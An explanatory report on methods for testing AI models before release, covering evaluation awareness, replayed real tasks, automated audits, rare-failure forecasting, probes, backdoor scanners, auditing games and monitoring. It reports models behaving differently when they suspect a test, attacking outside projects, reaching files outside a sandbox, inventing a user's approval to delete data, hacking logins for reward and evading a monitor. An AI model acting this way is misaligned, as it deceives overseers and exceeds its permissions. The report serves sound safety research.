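The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. Anthropic acknowledges that the invented scenarios in its automated audit may not unfold as real ones would, and that flaws in the simulated computers can reveal that the scenario is a test. The company starts some scenarios from real internal sessions, but only sparingly, because using too many could limit the audit to a few situations, and continuing another model's transcript may be unnatural for a new model.

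The most important tests are the hardest to make realistic. A test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to give it a chance to do so, and most ordinary work doesn't. The UK institute thought this difference in subject matter partly explained why models could tell its tests from real use.

A more capable candidate may also recognize tests that the reference model did not. Developers then need to improve the scenarios and rerun the reference model on them, as with any changed test. The institute did something similar for Opus 5, rerunning all of its tests on the released versions of the earlier models.

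### Replaying real work

Evaluators can also build tests from real tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's existing tests 99.72% of the time, and that a method called deployment simulation sharply reduced this rate. In this method, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the last response, and has the new model write its own. Another model simulates the results of any tools the new model uses.

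Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and Sol. A monitor looked for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a fall of 53%. Astra showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

Astra voiced awareness of being tested in too few tasks to explain why it had fewer flags than Sol. If Astra had behaved perfectly in that 9.6% of tasks and exactly like Sol in the rest, it would have had about 7 fewer flags than Sol, but it actually had 39 fewer. To account for the whole difference, it would have had to recognize about 53% of the tasks as tests, mostly without saying so. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

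OpenAI also checked how realistic the replays were by asking Sol to pick the real transcript from a pair. Sol mistakenly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, so it did only slightly better than guessing. This is encouraging, but Astra may be better than Sol at spotting a replay.

Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehavior. OpenAI judged misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning, and it found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal wrongdoing. The improvement also wasn't uniform, since the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release cites the lower number of serious flags as evidence of better alignment without mentioning evaluation awareness, which the longer system card discusses as a limitation.

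Replays of old conversations also include few examples of what users will try with a more capable model, and rewriting only the last response can't show how that model would have handled the whole job. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risk inside the company than for predicting behavior among customers. According to Digital Today, the method predicted most risks well but was wrong by a factor of ten or more for one kind of cheating by GPT-5.4.

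### Suppressing the signs of awareness

Researchers can also weaken the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and run the same scenarios again. If the model then behaves worse, its awareness of being tested was probably improving its score. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer considers this kind of work perhaps the most innovative part of that model's assessment.

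Unlike counting remarks, the method can test cause and effect. But if behavior stays the same, the researchers may have removed only part of the model's awareness. If it gets worse, they may have damaged something else, such as the model's sense of what is at stake. They can check for general damage by making random changes of the same size and comparing the results. A developer comparing versions this way would also have to confirm that the method works equally well on each, because training can change how a model represents a test internally.

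### Does awareness change what models do?

Models that recognize a test don't always behave better. In flagged transcripts from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to believe that the situation was fake and that testers were checking whether it would refuse a request, but it complied anyway. It also took unauthorized actions that it seemed to recognize as part of a test. Anthropic didn't regard any of these patterns as a sign of significant misalignment.

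These cases are evidence against the idea that models behave well whenever they notice a test. But Anthropic doesn't say how often each pattern occurred, and it can't observe what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

A model may even behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result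 would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use.

That explanation is reassuring only if the model's judgment is reliable. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their assignments. Anthropic now measures how readily its models take dangerous actions after deciding that a situation isn't real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions significantly less often than Mythos 5.

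## Methods that look beyond a fixed set of tests

Making tests more realistic helps when models can recognize tests, but it doesn't add the inputs missing from a regression suite. Developers can search for those inputs with AI investigators, estimate how often rare failures will occur, examine a model's internal activity, or check how the model was trained.

### Audits that invent new scenarios

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An AI investigator uses the seed to hold a multi-turn conversation with the target model, adapting to its replies, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial of 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models, in which the investigator drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri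 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and ways to make them harder to recognize as tests. Bloom, a related Anthropic tool, generates tests of a model's behavior from a seed. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Bloom's developers validated it on a small set of models with planted behaviors.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations based on some 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. The investigator could write the system prompt, invent the results of tools, write part of the model's replies, or go back and try a different approach, so one investigation could include dozens of conversations. The judge scored every transcript on several dozen kinds of behavior, whatever its subject, so it checked even a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda. Scoring this broadly may reveal problems that nobody expected in a given scenario, but it also makes the scores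 hard to interpret on their own, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The sample is small, so a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

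Besides the limited realism of its scenarios and simulated computers, Anthropic lists five blind spots in the audit:

- very long sessions, in which a user may gradually talk a model into misbehaving;
- groups of AI models working together, because the investigator has to play all the others;
- languages other than English;
- subtle misbehavior after a jailbreak, since the audit uses jailbreaks mostly to study misuse by users;
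- tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox.

Outside testers have found behavior that Anthropic's own evaluations missed. One of its partners put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that retrieved files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model didn't hide its actions or change anything outside the evaluation.

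Before publishing this list, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. According to the resulting review, the list left out some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are too rare to characterize with any feasible number of investigations. By the 3/n rule, even 4,100 independent sessions without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. An investigator is also no more likely than a human tester to guess a random password.

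### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test usually records whether a model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each query. For one specific sentence, they could calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even if it was one in a million. For harmful answers in general, they had to sample many answers to the same query.

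Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a larger set of queries will usually include worse ones. The researchers used extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They converted each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest score among n queries should rise linearly with ln n. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries. Along this line, log p shrinks toward zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

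In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 requests for instructions to make a poison. About one request in 100 has a p of at least one in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶), and the worst of the 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the next values are 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
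|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, 100,000 similar queries will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value; across all settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier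 to calculate than the probability that it would produce any useful instructions. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of queries.

The method can't predict a behavior that has no gradual tail. Suppose a backdoored model gives the poison instructions whenever a query contains a secret phrase, and otherwise behaves like the model in the example. Unless one of the 1,000 test queries contains the phrase, the ten highest scores will be the same as for the model without the backdoor, and so will the forecast. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when an attack fails.

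*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate p for a single query with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and correct for how much more likely it was than the original to produce them. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original. The original's failure rate is then about 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have shown no failures. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about this size. But the developer still has to choose the query, so the method doesn't help to find an unknown activating input.

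A model could also escape detection by misbehaving at random on a tiny fraction of requests. Anthropic tests whether its models can do this by telling them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the models had to find their own source of randomness, none took the action in 4,000 samples, where a model following the instruction would have taken it about 40 times. They took it at least occasionally when the prompt supplied a random string or a working procedure.

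### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers record that activity on contrasting pairs of inputs, find the direction in which the two sets differ, and score new inputs by how far their activity lies in that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes experiments with probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Given one input that makes the model misbehave and one ordinary input, the probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. It can do this even when researchers build it from general-purpose pairs that don't include the activating input.

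A probe this accurate could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of activating inputs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one request in a million contains the activating input, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The probe can detect hidden behavior only when the activating input is present, so it could help a developer monitor a released model but will miss the behavior in a regression test that never includes that input. An attacker who knows about the probe may also be able to train the model to evade it.

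Researchers can also use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal activity into separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Some features distinguished inputs that activated the backdoor from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew which inputs activated it. The features that detected these inputs didn't necessarily control the behavior, so switching them off might not remove the backdoor.

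### Comparing the internals of two models

Model diffing compares two models to find what changed. It suits developers who rerun tests on each version, because they have the weights of both the candidate and the reference model. But ordinary training also changes a model's internal activity almost everywhere, which can make a suspicious difference hard to find among harmless ones.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to remove most of the harmless differences:

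1. They take the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean.
2. They fine-tune the clean model until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. They run both models on a separate set of prompts and measure how much their internal activity still differs on each.
4. They examine the prompts with the largest differences.

The fine-tuned copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior, because the ordinary prompts don't trigger the hidden behavior. The two models should therefore disagree most on inputs that do trigger it and on similar inputs.

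In one trial, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On those prompts, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 3.7 on near misses. A backdoor that activated only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position was harder to detect, with a difference of 7.0 standard deviations on triggering prompts and 3.7 on near misses. The researchers also tried training a backdoored model to evade the method, but couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

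The method ranks prompts for a person to read. Some prompt will always rank first, even for a clean model, so these figures don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, including a few that the researchers requested because they were close to the activating inputs. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. That is plausible when the activating input is Harry Potter, but much less so when it is a random password.

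A developer could use its reference model as the clean one. But if the reference model already contained the backdoor, the copy might share it and match the candidate even on the activating input. Starting from an unrelated public model would avoid this problem.

### Reconstructing the activating input

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the activating input from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

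1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Some of these may repeat the planted training examples.
2. It searches the continuations for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a backdoor. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
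4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behavior.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the phrase activated the backdoor about half the time. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model usually ignored similar-looking phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase, and that their tests focused on fixed phrases rather than context-dependent conditions.

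Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends its scanner for backdoored models as one layer of defense among several. The largest model the researchers tested had 14 billion weights. In the scanner's final step, they used one check for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. Someone scanning a model with an unknown backdoor would need a suitable check for each kind of behavior it might have. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a regulator or customer who can only send the model queries can't use it.

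Not every backdoored model repeats its training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorized examples in their own backdoored model. Triggers defined by their meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports recovering some of these triggers in toy models but failing in more realistic settings.

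A developer may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding the input that activates it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that adversarial training applied to a model's internal activity removed backdoors better than the ordinary safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. It would still be hard for the developer to confirm that the backdoor was gone.

### Auditing games

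In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 using a model whose goal was to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it, and which they had trained to conceal that goal. Three of four teams found the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Auditors in a later contest on sandbagging did much worse.

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat because the players learn the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it 56 models, made by planting and concealing each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behavior.

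| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and unusual ways of prompting, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same unusual prompts, with a second AI model writing many varied versions | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

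Giving the agent five tools for examining a model's internal activity made almost no difference to its success rate when averaged over all the models. The tools raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on those with the strongest training against disclosure. Some of the tools did help with particular behaviors. For example, one group of models criticized proposed AI regulations. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words.

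The most relevant case for regression testing is a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for reading the model's internal activity helped. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what triggered the behavior. This probably worked because the model had been trained on many conversations with such users. The method might be less likely to reveal a backdoor planted with only a few examples.

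On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had trained these models on example conversations and then penalized them for revealing their behavior. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But the test was easier than a real audit in one way, because the agent knew that every model had a behavior to find. AuditBench therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none.

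The agent often failed to use good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where one particular tool was available, the agent never tried it. When given Petri's summaries, it spent time on problems they suggested, such as self-preservation, and asked the model roughly a third as many questions of its own. In another case, the summaries directly described a model's rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

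### Reviewing the training data

A developer can also look for the causes of bad behavior in the training data and tasks. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic read transcripts and found that some computer tasks began with a login screen but didn't supply a password. The model earned rewards for guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a test with other computer tasks. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess the login details every time, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks about 20% of the time.

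Anthropic had screened these tasks before training, but with older models that couldn't find some of the loopholes, and it hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its screening. A full audit found that about half of its computer-use tasks rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic removed them from later training runs. It found the behavior by reviewing the training, then wrote a test for it.

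Data review is much less likely to catch a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of harmless ones. It may also miss inductive backdoors, whose training examples each look harmless. An insider who can edit the weights directly doesn't need to leave anything in the training data.

### Signed records of training

Tamper-evident records could address that last problem. For each training step, the developer's computers would record fingerprints of the starting weights, the data, the code, the random numbers and the resulting weights, and sign the record with a key that no single employee controls. Each step's starting weights would have to match the previous step's resulting weights, so replacing the weights between steps would create a detectable mismatch.

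An auditor could then rerun a random sample of steps. Suppose training takes 100,000 steps and an insider falsified the records of 100 of them. Rerunning 3,000 steps would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, and would take about 3% of the original computing. If the insider needed to falsify only 10 steps, the auditor would have to rerun about 26,000 for the same chance.

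Because of rounding errors, a rerun may not produce exactly the same weights even when nobody has cheated. The auditor would have to accept small differences, and an insider could try to hide changes within them. The developer would also have to generate the random numbers in a way that no employee could influence, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone can plant a backdoor in some simple models by tampering only with these numbers. Even a perfect record shows only that the developer trained on the listed data, which may be poisoned.

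### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers real inputs, including ones no tester thought of. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of new models and found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user. A random sample of 4,100 responses would probably contain no cases this rare. Anthropic's audit still found a similar tendency, because many of its scenarios give the model a reason to bypass approval.

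A monitor can also miss harmful behavior. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 ordinary work on a real Linux computer and told it to complete a harmful task as well. Opus 4.8, which could see everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, watched for signs of the harmful task. Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task undetected in 13% of attempts when it could reason at length first, and in 22% when it couldn't. These were the highest rates of any model Anthropic had released.

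Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first failure. This may be acceptable for a fault that causes many small harms, because the developer can fix it after the first few. Monitoring is little use against a backdoor that an attacker needs to activate only once.

### Reviewing every change to the weights

A developer that reviews a model only when a test score changes will overlook any hidden behavior that doesn't affect the scores. It could instead review every candidate whose weights differ from those of the last reviewed version. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two sets of weights is easy and prevents disputes about whether a change is "significant".

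The drawback of these methods is their cost. Anthropic says only that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 took "many person-days of expert time", so the figures below are invented. A developer releases 40 updates a year, and its regression suite flags 10 of them. Running the suite takes 5 person-days, and a full review takes 200. A shorter "change review" takes 20 person-days, in which reviewers check the training records and data, audit the model with new scenarios, and compare the internal activity of the earlier and updated models. Each person-day costs $2,000.

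| Rule | Person-days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review only when a score moves | 2,200 | $4.4 million |
| Change review of every update, and full review when a score moves | 3,000 | $6.0 million |
| Full review of every update | 8,000 | $16.0 million |

Suppose one in 200 updates contains a dangerous hidden behavior that doesn't affect the scores. The 30 updates the suite doesn't flag each year would then include such a behavior about once every seven years. If a change review catches 22% of these behaviors, the success rate on the hardest AuditBench models, it would catch one about every 30 years, at a cost of about $48 million each. Full reviews of every update would cost at least $77 million per behavior caught, even if they never missed any. The change review is the better value, and $48 million is a reasonable price for preventing a catastrophe but not a minor fault.

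The estimate depends heavily on the one-in-200 figure, and nobody knows the true rate. It also assumes that hidden behaviors are accidents spread evenly across updates. An insider who knows that the developer never examines updates with steady scores will tamper with one of those updates. If the developer reviews every change, the insider can no longer avoid review, which may deter some attempts even if reviews catch fewer than a quarter of attempts.

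Training changes the weights at every step, so to be practical the rule should apply only to candidates for release or for important internal use. Compressing a model also changes its weights, but often has little effect on its behavior, so it might need only part of the change review. The fingerprint should also cover the system prompt, tools and safeguards.
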